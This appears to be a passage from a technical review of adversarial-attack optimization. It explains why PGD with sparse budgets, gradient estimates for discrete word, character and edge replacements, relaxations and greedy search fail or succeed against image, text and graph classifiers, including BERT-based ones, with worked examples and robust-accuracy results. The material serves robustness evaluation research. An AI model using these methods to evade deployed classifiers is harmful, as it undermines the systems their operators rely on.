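margin = 12 − 9p − 8q − r − s

Suppose the changes may total at most 2, the step size is 0.1, and the search starts from a bad point, with r and s at 1. The projection subtracts the same amount from every change until the total is 2, while keeping each feature between 0 and 1.

| Iteration | After the gradient step | After the projection | Margin |
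|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 10 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.8, 1.1, 1.1) | (0.425, 0.325, 0.625, 0.625) | 4.325 |
| 2 | (1.325, 1.125, 0.725, 0.725) | (0.85, 0.65, 0.25, 0.25) | −1.35 |
| 3 | (1.75, 1.45, 0.35, 0.35) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | −5 |

The search recovers from its bad start in three iterations and reaches the best permitted change. A smaller step would take longer but end in the same place. Lu (2026) explains in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* that on a closed convex set, the points where PGD stops don't depend on the step size. PGD stops only where no permitted direction leads downhill. A neural network's margin isn't convex, so that point need not be the global minimum.

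### The exact projection for a capped count

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PGD to a budget of k pixels. Their version, PGD0, needs the nearest image that differs from the original in at most k pixels and keeps every pixel within its range. It finds that image exactly, in three stages:

1. Clip every pixel to its permitted range.
2. For each pixel, compute the gain, which is the squared distance from the unprojected pixel to its original value, minus the squared distance from the unprojected pixel to its clipped value.
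3. Keep the clipped values of the k pixels with the largest gains, and restore all the others.

Without range limits, the projection keeps the k largest changes, but with them it can keep a smaller change over a larger one. Suppose the gradient step moves one grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.7, and only one pixel may change. The first moved twice as far, but clipping brings it back to 1, so its gain is 1² − 0.9² = 0.19. The second needs no clipping, so its gain is 0.5² = 0.25, and the projection keeps it instead.

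Sorting the gains is fast. On MNIST digits, PGD0 took 0.06 seconds per image for one budget, while CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's other attack, took 9.8 seconds. CornerSearch tries extreme values for each pixel alone, then tests random combinations of the most effective changes.

Projecting onto the set of permitted images is easy even though the set isn't convex, but the nearest permitted image may not have a low margin. This can make the search fail in several ways, which need different fixes.

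### No slope to follow

Here is PGD0 on the five-feature example, with a budget of 2 and a step of 0.5 times the gradient. The gradient stays at its starting value of (−1, −0.9, −0.8, 0, 0) while d + e is below 1.

| Iteration | After the gradient step | After the projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) | 1.595 |
| 2 | (1, 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 0.69 |
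| 3 | (1.5, 1.35, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 |

After that, the search stays at {a, b} with a margin of 0.6, which wrongly suggests that two changes can't flip the decision. With a budget of 3, it settles on {a, b, c} with a margin of −0.2. Someone who raised the budget one feature at a time would therefore report a minimum of three, even though changing just d and e flips the decision.

A different step size wouldn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. A random start might help, but it would have to change d and e, one of 10 possible pairs, and raise them enough for their sum to pass 1. The slope on each would then be −3, and the search would go straight to the minimum. In a 784-pixel image with only one such pair, a random start would find it one time in 306,936 at best, and a search with ten random starts about one time in 30,000.

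Those odds describe a bad case, because many images have more than one set of pixels that flips the decision. A search for any successful change needs to find only one of them. The odds matter more when the cap is close to the fewest changes that can flip the decision, since fewer sets of pixels work at that size.

### Features that lock each other out

Outside adversarial research, PGD with a capped count is known as iterative hard thresholding. Beck and Eldar (2012), in *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, worked out exactly where it can come to rest when features have no range limits. If the search has used its whole budget, two conditions must hold:

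- The gradient is zero on every altered feature.
- On every unaltered feature, the step size times the size of the gradient is no larger than the smallest change in the current support.

Such a point is called L-stationary, where L is 1 divided by the step size. The second condition causes a problem even when no slopes are missing. An unaltered feature starts each iteration with zero change, so it can enter the support only if a single step moves it further than the smallest existing change. With a step size of 0.1 and existing changes of size 1, its gradient must exceed 10 in magnitude.

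PGD can stall on the four-feature linear classifier when a cap of two changed features replaces the limit on total change. With the same step size and the same bad start, (0, 0, 1, 1), the gradient step again gives (0.9, 0.8, 1.1, 1.1). The projection keeps the two largest changes and clips them to 1, which gives (0, 0, 1, 1) again. Every later step repeats this, so the margin stays at 10, although changing both p and q would lower it to −5. Sorting the features by their separate effects finds p and q immediately, so PGD with a capped count can fail even on a problem that has an easy exact solution.

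A larger step is the obvious remedy, and here it works. A step size of 1 would move p and q by 9 and 8, and they would replace r and s in the first iteration. On curved functions, though, larger steps bring their own trouble. One of Beck and Eldar's examples, with numbers filled in, is to minimise

0.9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²

when at most one of x and y may differ from zero. The best answer is x = 0, y = 1, with a value of 0.9. Suppose the search starts at x = 1, y = 0, where the value is 1. The gradient on y is −2, so a step size below 0.5 moves y by less than 1. That isn't enough to displace x, and the search never leaves.

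With a step size of 0.75, y moves to 1.5 and replaces x. In the next iteration, x moves by 1.35 while y falls back to 0.75, so x returns. The iteration after that brings back y at 1.5, and the search alternates between the two forever, with values of 1.15 and 1.11. Even a search that started at the best answer would leave it. No step size both guarantees convergence and avoids the wrong resting point, because in this example the theory guarantees convergence only for step sizes below 0.5.

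In another of their examples, the search can come to rest only at the best answer when the step size is between about 0.005 and 0.02. Below 0.005, it can also get stuck at a much worse point. People often shrink the step when a search behaves erratically, and here that could introduce this problem.

PGD0 takes very large steps in practice. It divides the gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, so the step size is the total movement across the image. Zhong and Liu set it to about 471 when they tested PGD0 on colour images with 3,072 values. That averages 0.15 per value, and a value with about 6.5 times the average gradient magnitude moves by its whole range. Strong pixels can therefore displace weak ones more easily than in the linear example. However, the search then uses a slope measured at one point to predict the effect of a jump across the whole range.

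### Progress that disappears

In the trace of the five-feature example, c rose to 0.4 and went back to 0 in every iteration. After a hundred iterations, the gradient would have moved c by a total of 40, but it would still end at 0. Under the L1 limit, p and q kept part of what they gained, so the gains added up.

This matters most for complements with a weak slope. Suppose the margin in the five-feature example also fell by 0.05 for every unit of d or e. With a step of 0.5 times the gradient, each would grow by 0.025 per iteration. If they could keep those gains, their sum would pass 1 after 21 iterations, and the slope would then be steep enough to carry them the rest of the way. But with a budget of 2, the projection resets both to zero at every iteration because a and b have larger changes, so d and e never build up even though the gradient points the right way throughout.

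### What a resting point proves

The conditions that a best answer must satisfy can be ranked from weakest to strongest. Beck and Eldar illustrate this with an example similar to the five-feature one. They use a quadratic function of five variables, at most two of which may be nonzero, so there are ten possible pairs.

| Condition | Ways of improving that it rules out | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
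| Basic feasibility | Adjusting the variables already in use | 10 |
| L-stationarity, with L = 6 | Also, bringing in a variable with one gradient step of size 1/6 | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise optimality | Replacing any one variable with any other, at any value | 1 |

Basic feasibility is weak because it doesn't compare supports. The usual test for a minimum, which looks for a small permitted move that leads downhill, doesn't compare them either. Bergamaschi, Cristofari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning* that this is because no small move can bring in a new feature once the budget is full, as at {a, b} in the five-feature example. In a quadratic example like this one, every support has at least one point that passes the test.

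Here, the only pair that passes the strictest test is the best answer, but in other cases a worse pair can pass too. In the five-feature example, both {d, e} and {a, b} pass. Replacing just one of a and b with any other feature raises the margin, and reaching {d, e} requires replacing both. Even a search whose result always passed the strictest test could therefore return {a, b}.

Iterative hard thresholding guarantees only the middle condition, L-stationarity, and only for functions whose gradient changes gradually. Moving the input by some distance must never change the gradient by more than a fixed constant times that distance. If the step size is below 1 divided by this constant and the function is bounded below, the function's value never rises from one iteration to the next, and any point the search converges to is L-stationary.

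Despite that guarantee, the method often misses the best answer in practice. Beck and Eldar ran it from 1,000 random starts on a least-squares problem, again with five variables and at most two nonzero. It reached the best answer 329 times with one step size and 340 times with another. A method that directly compares single replacements reached it 813 times. The function was convex, so the failures came from the cap on nonzero variables.

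Some least-squares problems have a much stronger guarantee. Suppose someone wants to recover a hidden list of numbers, at most k of which are nonzero, from measurements that are each a weighted sum of the list. Lu presents a proof, due to Jain and colleagues, that iterative hard thresholding with a step size of 1 recovers the list if the measurements have the restricted isometry property. This property means that when at most 3k entries of the list change, the squared length of the change in the measurements, suitably scaled, is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the squared length of the change in the list. Under this condition, the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each iteration.

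Classifiers don't meet these conditions. A ReLU network's gradient can jump at a crease, as the slope on d does when d + e passes 1, so no constant limits how fast the gradient changes. Replacing the ReLUs with smooth units could avoid that problem, but the general guarantee would still be only L-stationarity.

The restricted isometry property fails even for a linear margin. The margin is a single number, so one can always change two features in proportions that leave it unchanged. The property doesn't allow this even when k is 1, because it then applies to changes of up to three features. It also excludes features like d, which have no effect alone. Recovery from measurements is easy because every small set of entries affects the measurements differently, but a margin doesn't contain enough information to distinguish one set from another.

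### Separating which pixels from how much

Zhong and Liu designed their attack, Sparse-PGD, to stop the projection from discarding information. PGD0 stores only the altered image, so it keeps no record of earlier updates to pixels outside the support. Sparse-PGD stores a score for every pixel and a magnitude for every colour value, which is how far that value would change if its pixel were in use. A mask contains 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the magnitudes by the mask gives the actual change.

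Each iteration measures the gradient of the loss at the altered image and then does three things:

- It moves the magnitudes by a quarter of the full range, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
- It adjusts the scores according to the gradient times the magnitude, which estimates how much the loss would rise if that pixel counted for more.
- It picks the k highest scores again to make the new mask.

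The selection of the highest scores changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Sparse-PGD therefore passes each score through a sigmoid, a smooth function whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ignores the selection step when computing the scores' gradient.

The scores address the last two failures. A pixel outside the mask keeps whatever score it has gained, so weak evidence can build up over many iterations. A pixel also no longer has to exceed the size of an existing change in one step, because its place in the mask depends on its score.

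The attack can also use either of two gradients to update the magnitudes. The true gradient is zero for the magnitudes of pixels outside the mask, because they don't affect the current image, so at most k pixels get new magnitudes in each iteration. The unprojected gradient, as Zhong and Liu call it, multiplies by the sigmoid of the score instead of the mask. Every pixel can then update its magnitude, so one that enters the mask later may already have a useful value. They run both versions because the true gradient is better at refining a set of pixels and the unprojected gradient is better at exploring.

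Finally, if the attack hasn't succeeded and the mask hasn't changed for three iterations in a row, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores. Without new scores, the mask tends to get stuck, because a small change in the scores often leaves their order the same.

Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time on a network trained to resist L1 changes, with a budget of 20 pixels. PGD0 without restarts left a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Splitting the change into magnitudes and a mask weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding random redraws lowered it to 18.1%. The split therefore didn't help until the mask had scores that could accumulate. These results are also the best evidence that lost progress and locked-out pixels matter in trained networks as well as in small examples, although the test can't separate their effects.

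Sparse-PGD doesn't fix a missing slope, though *SegPAR* (Song, GO and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the remedy for PGD0's tendency to get stuck in local optima. In the five-feature example, a mask that selects a and b gives d and e a gradient of zero, so neither their scores nor their magnitudes change in either version. Only a random redraw can select them, and 10,000 iterations allow at most about 3,300 redraws. That is plenty for ten pairs, provided the stored magnitudes of d and e happen to add up to more than 1. With 306,936 pairs, the chance of selecting the right one is about 1%.

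### How much the failures cost

Zhong and Liu compared attacks on the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each attack could change at most 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. They gave PGD0 300 iterations per attack, five restarts, and a separate attempt at each of the nine wrong classes. PGD0 took 750 minutes to attack 1,000 images, while each version of Sparse-PGD took about 45 minutes.

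Of the 15 networks, 14 were adversarially trained, meaning their developers attacked the training images and trained the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Some used TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on ordinary images against resistance to attack. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The Sparse-PGD column shows the result of the better of its two versions on each network. Sparse-RS is a random search that doesn't use gradients. For the combined attack, an image counts as misclassified if Sparse-RS or either version of Sparse-PGD succeeds.

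| Training | No attack | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ changes (4 networks) | 84.6–92.4 | 21.4–29.3 | 9.0–9.9 | 6.1–8.5 | 5.3–6.7 |
| Against L2 changes (4 networks) | 89.8–95.2 | 17.2–31.8 | 5.8–15.8 | 10.5–18.8 | 4.9–14.1 |
| Against L1 changes (2 networks) | 76.2–80.7 | 37.1–39.8 | 17.9–18.1 | 24.6–25.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
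| Against PGD0 | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Against PGD0, with TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Against Sparse-PGD, with TRADES (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Two other gradient-based attacks were mostly even weaker than PGD0. SparseFool left higher robust accuracy on all 15 networks, and SAIF on 12. SAIF also splits the change into magnitudes and a mask but updates them by a different rule, which fits the finding that the split alone doesn't help.

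With a budget of 20 pixels, PGD0 does almost as well as the best attack on the ordinary network, because most of these images need fewer changes than that and many sets of pixels work. With 10 pixels, PGD0 leaves 11.5% of images correctly classified, while the combined attack leaves 0.5%. PGD0 therefore does worse as the budget approaches the minimum, which is where someone looking for the smallest change needs it to be reliable.

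The errors are much larger on networks trained against PGD0. Testing the network trained with TRADES using PGD0 gives a robust accuracy of 61.1%, but the true figure is at most 4.5%. The training had mostly made the network resistant to PGD0 specifically. Sparse-PGD has the same problem with networks trained against it. On sAT, it measures a robust accuracy of 75.3%, only slightly below PGD0's 78.0%, while random search lowers the figure to 36.2%. Training against Sparse-PGD produced a far more robust network than training against PGD0, but testing with Sparse-PGD alone would overstate that network's robust accuracy by 39 percentage points.

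PGD0 showed signs of stalling when it first appeared. Croce and Hein tested it and CornerSearch on an MNIST network trained with L∞ adversarial training, letting each attack change up to 15 pixels. The network's robust accuracy was 60.0% against PGD0 and 0.0% against CornerSearch.

### When random search beats the gradient

An attack that can use the gradient has more information than one that can't, so it should do at least as well. When it does worse, researchers suspect gradient masking, where the gradient doesn't lead to changes that would work, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. Zhong and Liu find this problem across attacks that limit the number of changed pixels, and they blame the projection onto a non-convex set. The gradient step changes every pixel, the projection undoes almost all of those changes, and the remaining change can point in a very different direction.

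That can't be the whole explanation, because the projection is the same for every network. Sparse-RS beats Sparse-PGD on all four networks trained against L∞ changes and all four trained against sparse changes, but it loses on all six trained against L1 or L2 changes. The training method must therefore affect how much the projection hurts. One plausible reason is that adversarial training reinforces any defence that works against the attack in use, including making the gradient misleading after projection. This would explain the largest gaps, which occur on networks trained against PGD0 and Sparse-PGD, but not the smaller gap on the L∞ networks.

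Random search has a harder time when there are more sets of pixels to choose from. On traffic signs resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with a budget of 600 pixels, Sparse-RS left an ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 18.0%, compared with 0.3% for Sparse-PGD. On a network trained against PGD0, the figures were 37.6% and 0.0%. Even at this size, however, which attack is stronger depends on how the network was trained. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, with a budget of 200 pixels, Sparse-RS was the weaker attack on the network trained against PGD0, leaving a robust accuracy of 6.8% compared with 1.8% for Sparse-PGD. It was the stronger attack on the network trained against Sparse-PGD, where the figures were 61.4% and 77.8%.

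Random search also needs many iterations. Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD for up to 10,000 iterations, and Sparse-RS was still improving at the end. With fewer than about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD was well ahead, and below 100, Sparse-RS became very weak. Adversarial training has to attack every batch of training images, so it has time for only about 20 iterations per batch, in which random search achieves almost nothing. Developers therefore train against the gradient attack, which is fast enough, even though its test results are most misleading on the networks this training produces.

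## Why a gradient misjudges a jump between discrete values

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and many features can't change by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. A word can't change gradually into another word, an applicant's occupation comes from a fixed list, and a link between two documents is either there or not. The resulting errors occur even when only one feature changes, so they add to the problems that a budget causes for PGD.

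### Estimating a replacement from the slope

Computing a gradient requires turning the values into numbers. One-hot encoding represents a feature with V possible values as a list of V numbers, with a 1 for the current value and a 0 for every other. If the possible words are "good", "fine" and "dull", then "good" is (1, 0, 0) and "dull" is (0, 0, 1). Replacing "good" with "dull" adds (−1, 0, 1) to the list, which changes two numbers but counts as one changed feature.

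The gradient has an entry for each number in the list. To estimate the effect of replacing value u with value v, one multiplies the gradient by the difference between their encodings:

estimated change in margin = gradient · (encoding of v − encoding of u)

The estimate is the gradient entry for v minus the entry for u. If the entries for "good", "fine" and "dull" are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.9, the estimate is −0.3 for switching from "good" to "fine" and −1.1 for switching from "good" to "dull".

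Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate, with a loss in place of the margin, to attack a classifier that reads news stories character by character. Testing every single-character replacement in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 takes 13,800 runs of the classifier. The estimate ranks them all after one run and one gradient computation.

The same method works on graphs. A graph neural network classifies each node, such as a scientific paper, from its own attributes and those of the nodes it links to. Each possible link, or edge, is a feature with the value 0 or 1. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes a widely used attack that flips the edge with the best estimate, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the budget runs out.

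### Where the error comes from

The estimate is exact if the margin is linear in the feature's encoding while the other features stay fixed. This is true of linear classifiers, and of a margin that contains a product such as d × e if only one of the two changes. In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact for a particular replacement if no ReLU switches on or off along the straight line between the two encodings.

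For a smooth margin m, Taylor's theorem gives the error. Let δ be the difference between the encodings and H the matrix of second derivatives at some point on the line between them:

m(x + δ) = m(x) + gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

If the curvature is at most ξ in every direction, the last term is at most ½ξ times the squared length of δ. Halving the change to a pixel halves the estimated gain but divides this limit by four, so a small enough step downhill always lowers the margin. A one-hot replacement always has a squared length of 2, so the error can be as large as ξ, and no smaller step is possible. For this reason, *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that flipping the edge with the largest gradient isn't guaranteed to help the attacker.

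Text networks usually convert each word into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. When one word replaces another, the error in the gradient's estimate depends on the distance between their embeddings. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart, and that ReLUs break the smoothness the estimate relies on.

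A more basic problem is that two classifiers can agree on every real input and still have different gradients. Let t be 0 for a feature's current value and 1 for its replacement. The margins 1 − 2t and 1 − 2t² are equal at both values, but their slopes at t = 0 are −2 and 0. Training uses only real inputs, so it doesn't directly control the slopes between them.

### Three jumps

Each of these margins depends on a single feature, which must be 0 or 1 and starts at 0.

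| Example | Margin | Slope at 0 | Estimated margin at 1 | Real margin at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late drop | 1 − 4 max(0, t − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Early drop | 1 − 3 min(t, 0.2) | −3 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Dip | 0.5 − 4 min(t, 1 − t) | −4 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

In the late drop, the replacement flips the decision, but a search that ranks replacements by slope puts it last. In the early drop, the margin follows its initial slope only until t = 0.2 and then stays level. The total fall is 0.6, so a feature with a steady slope of −1 would lower the margin more despite ranking lower. In the dip, the margin falls until t = 0.5 and then returns to its starting value, so the replacement has no net effect.

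The five-feature example has the late-drop problem if its features can only be 0 or 1. Once a search has changed d, d + e − 1 is exactly 0, which puts the last ReLU at its kink. Standard software sets the slope to zero there, so the estimated effect of changing e is zero, but changing e would lower the margin from 2.5 to −0.5. A gradient search can therefore miss the minimum change even after making one of the two changes it requires.

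The real effect of a jump is the average slope over the jump. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, therefore average an edge's slope at five evenly spaced points. For the late drop, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 0, 0, −4, −4 and −4. Their mean is −2.4, much closer to the real change of −2 than the original estimate of 0. For the dip, the mean is 0.8, which is closer to the real change of 0 than the original estimate of −4.

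Liu and colleagues apply the correction only to the 64 edges with the steepest starting slopes, so it would miss an edge with a late drop. The correction also saves little time. It handles the 64 edges in four batches of 16, which takes 20 gradient computations in total, each roughly as slow as three plain runs of the model. Running the model on each of the 64 altered graphs would take about as long and give the exact effects.

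### How the estimates do on real classifiers

Liu and colleagues plot the slope for four real edges as each edge's value moves from 0 to 1. The starting slope is too high for three of them and too low for the fourth. Correcting this made only a modest difference. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, removing both the correction and the shortlist of 64 edges raised accuracy after the attack by about 0.8 percentage points on average. These attacks altered the graph before the network was trained, so they are only indirect evidence about changing the input to a trained classifier.

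*EvA* (2025) reports that flipping an edge can raise the loss when the gradient indicates a fall, and vice versa. It gives this as a reason to replace gradients with an evolutionary search that compares actual altered graphs.

The clearest figures for text come from Lei and colleagues, who attacked a classifier that labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Each attack could replace up to 20% of a review's words with words of similar meaning.

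| How the attack chooses replacements | Success rate | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| From one gradient, taken at the original text | 9.1% | 0.03 |
| By running the classifier on each replacement | 45.0% | 0.21 |
| By using the gradient to pick words, then running the classifier on their replacements | 55.9% | 0.05 |

This suggests that gradients are better at showing which words matter than at predicting the effect of a particular replacement. But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference. The 9.1% also reflects the error from changing many words based on one gradient. The classifier's output also had some random noise, which Lei and colleagues think hurt the 45.0% method because it changes one word at a time and each change has a small effect.

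HotFlip did much better on AG News, a collection of news stories in four topics. It recomputes the gradient after each change and keeps the ten most promising altered texts at every step. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, it got the classifier to choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. But a search can succeed even if the gradient ranks the possible changes badly, as long as many of them work, which is less likely when the limit is close to the fewest changes that can flip the classifier.

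Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing up to two whole words in film reviews. They required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and found successful changes for only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had got right. These rules left few words to choose from, so the low figure needn't mean the estimates were poor.

### Mixtures of values

Another approach is to solve a relaxation, an easier problem in which discrete features can vary continuously, and then convert the result to valid discrete values. To represent a word, the search gives every word in the vocabulary a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to 1. The possible lists of weights form a simplex, whose corners are the one-hot encodings. The network receives the weighted average of the embeddings, so it can process a mixture of 60% "good" and 40% "dull", although no text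 contains such a word.

In the dip example, t is the weight on the new value. Gradient descent leads to t = 0.5, where the margin is −1.5 and the decision flips. Rounding must give either the old value (t = 0) or the new one (t = 1), and the margin is 0.5 at both, so no rounding rule can flip the decision. The rounding gap is the margin at the discrete input minus the margin at the relaxed answer it was rounded from, which here is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.

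The rounding rule does matter in the early drop. The search can stop at t = 0.2, where the margin has already reached its minimum of 0.4. Rounding to the nearest real value returns the search to t = 0, where the margin is 1, whereas rounding up keeps the margin at 0.4.

A relaxation can also prove that no change works. Every real input is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so the lowest relaxed margin is never above the lowest real one. In the early drop, the lowest relaxed margin is 0.4, which proves that the replacement can't flip the decision. The proof requires the true minimum of the relaxed problem, and gradient descent on a neural network may find only a local one. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this difficulty by simplifying the network until a formula gives the optimum. That optimum limits how much flipping on/off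 attributes can disturb the original network. The paper then uses it to score each attribute, and builds a real attack from the highest-scoring flips that are possible.

### Drawing real values at random

The search can also treat the weights as probabilities for drawing real inputs, and lower the average margin of those draws instead of the margin of one blended input. In the dip example with even odds, the blended input has a margin of −1.5, but the average margin of the draws is 0.5. At least one of the real inputs always has a margin as low as the average or lower.

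Averaging over draws can also produce a slope where blended inputs have none. In the five-feature example, suppose each feature changes from 0 to 1 with probability 0.4, which makes two changes on average. The chance that both d and e change is the product of their probabilities, so the average margin falls by 1.2 per unit of d's probability. This is steeper than the slope of 1 for a, so gradient descent leads to {d, e}. With blended inputs, d + e is only 0.8, so d and e still have no slope and the search ends at {a, b}. The benefit shrinks as the number of features grows. With 784 features and the same budget, each probability would start at about 0.0026, and the slope for d would be less than 0.01.

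A random draw jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient of its own. The Gumbel-softmax method approximates it in three steps:

1. Add random noise, from a distribution named after Gumbel, to each value's score.
2. Divide the results by a number T, called the temperature.
3. Exponentiate them and scale them to add up to 1, which gives a weight for each value.

*In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) explains why this works. Each value has the highest noisy score with exactly the probability that the noise-free scores define, and as T approaches zero, the weights approach the one-hot encoding of the highest-scoring value. Draws at a low temperature therefore resemble real inputs, while those at a high temperature are blends. In the dip example with even odds, no draws should flip the decision, but 75% do at T = 1 and about 10% do at T = 0.1. Lowering the temperature also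 makes the gradient noisier, because most draws then barely change with the scores and a few change very sharply.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to text classifiers. The attack adjusts the scores for 100 steps, with ten draws per step, and tries to push the margin below zero by a buffer of 3, 5 or 10. Some real texts drawn from the final scores still fail to flip the decision, so the attack draws up to 100 and stops at the first that works. Against classifiers built on the language model BERT, it cut accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews.

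Those results already include any losses from rounding, so rounding can have made the attack fail on at most a few per cent of the texts. But the attack doesn't limit how many words it changes. It penalises unnatural text and changes of meaning, and within those constraints it can change extra words to increase its buffer. A minimum change has no extra words, so rounding is likely to cause more failures in a search for one.

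### Rounding a graph

For graphs, the relaxation gives every possible edge flip a weight from 0 to 1 and limits the total weight to the budget. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) run PGD on these weights, using the same projection that worked for an L1 limit. They then treat the weights as probabilities, draw 20 graphs and keep the most damaging one within the budget. On Cora, a network of scientific papers that cite one another, a budget of 5% of the edges raised the share of misclassified papers from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack that flipped one edge at a time reached 25.2%.

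Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, extended the method to much larger graphs by working on a random block of possible edges at a time. On a version of Cora with a budget of 10%, their relaxed attack reduced accuracy to 64.5%, and their greedy one reduced it to 62.2%, so greedy search was slightly stronger here. The choice of loss may explain the disagreement. Another greedy attack in their tests reduced accuracy to 73.6% with the usual loss and to 64.1% with a loss that ignores nodes the network already misclassifies. That gap is larger than the difference between greedy and relaxed attacks in either study, so these results don't show which approach is weakened more by its approximations.

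Random draws can also exceed the budget, because the weights control only the average number of flips. If ten edges each have a weight of 0.5 and the budget is five, about 38% of draws flip more than five edges. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead keeps the edges with the largest weights, up to the budget. This never exceeds the budget, but it yields only one candidate, while 20 random draws give 20 chances to find a good one.

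Rounding during the search is worse than rounding at the end because it erases small gains, as PGD0's projection does. The attack in *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) therefore rounds only after the last step.

How much that final rounding can worsen the objective depends on how far the weights are from whole numbers. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026), which chooses whole-number weights for data points in a statistical analysis, derives a limit for smooth objectives. Rounding worsens the objective by at most the gradient times the move, plus ½ξ times the squared length of the move. Rounding k weights of 0.5 gives a squared length of k/4, compared with k/100 for weights of 0.9. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to them, and Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the error directly.

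## Why greedy search misses changes that work only together

A search can avoid the errors of gradient estimates by running the classifier on each possible change. Forward greedy search does this one feature at a time. In each round, it tries changing each remaining feature on top of its earlier changes, and keeps the change that lowers the margin most. It stops when the decision flips.

On the five-feature example, each trial gives the following margin:

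| Round | a | b | c | d | e | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | a |
| 2 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | b |
| 3 | – | – | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | c |

Every number in the table is exact, yet the greedy search ends with {a, b, c} when changing d and e would have been enough. It never picks d or e because neither has any effect unless the other changes too. It also saves little work in an example this small. It runs the classifier 12 times, while testing all 5 single features and all 10 pairs takes 15 runs and finds the minimum.

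### Complements and substitutes

The gain of a set of features is the most that the margin can fall when only those features may change. Features d and e are complements because each has a gain of 0 on its own, but together they have a gain of 3.

Substitutes are features whose joint gain is less than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a classifier labels the phrase "not bad" as praise. Changing "not" to "very" flips the label to criticism, and so does changing "bad" to "good". Making both changes gives "very good", which is praise again. An attacker allowed to change both words therefore gains no more than one allowed to change only the better word.

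Neither property is the same as non-convexity. A sum of stumps can have a jagged, non-convex margin, but its features contribute separately, so they are neither complements nor substitutes, and greedy search finds the minimum. A convex margin, on the other hand, can contain complements. Take two features that start at 0 and can rise to 1, with

margin = 1 + 4(d − e)² − d − e

This function has a valley along the line d = e. Changing d alone lowers the margin by at most 0.0625, at d = 1/8, because moving further up the valley's side raises the margin again. Raising both features to 1 lowers it by 2 and flips the decision. Gradient descent would find this change easily because it moves both features at once. Greedy search changes one feature at a time, so its first step has to leave the valley floor. If a third feature lowered the margin by 0.1, greedy search would pick that feature first and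 end up with three changes instead of two.

### When greedy search comes close

Greedy search has a guarantee when the gain is submodular, which means that adding a feature never helps more when the set is already larger. If S is a subset of T and j is a feature outside T, then

gain(S with j) − gain(S) ≥ gain(T with j) − gain(T)

*On Maximization of Weakly Modular Functions* (2018) defines supermodular functions by reversing this inequality. When the gain is submodular, features can be substitutes but not complements. The gain in the five-feature example is supermodular, because d and e are complements and the effects of the other features add up.

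The guarantee also requires the gain to be monotone, meaning that adding a feature to the set never lowers it. This always holds here, because a search that may change an extra feature can leave it alone. Under these conditions, greedy search with k changes achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain with k changes. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) credits Nemhauser and colleagues with the proof.

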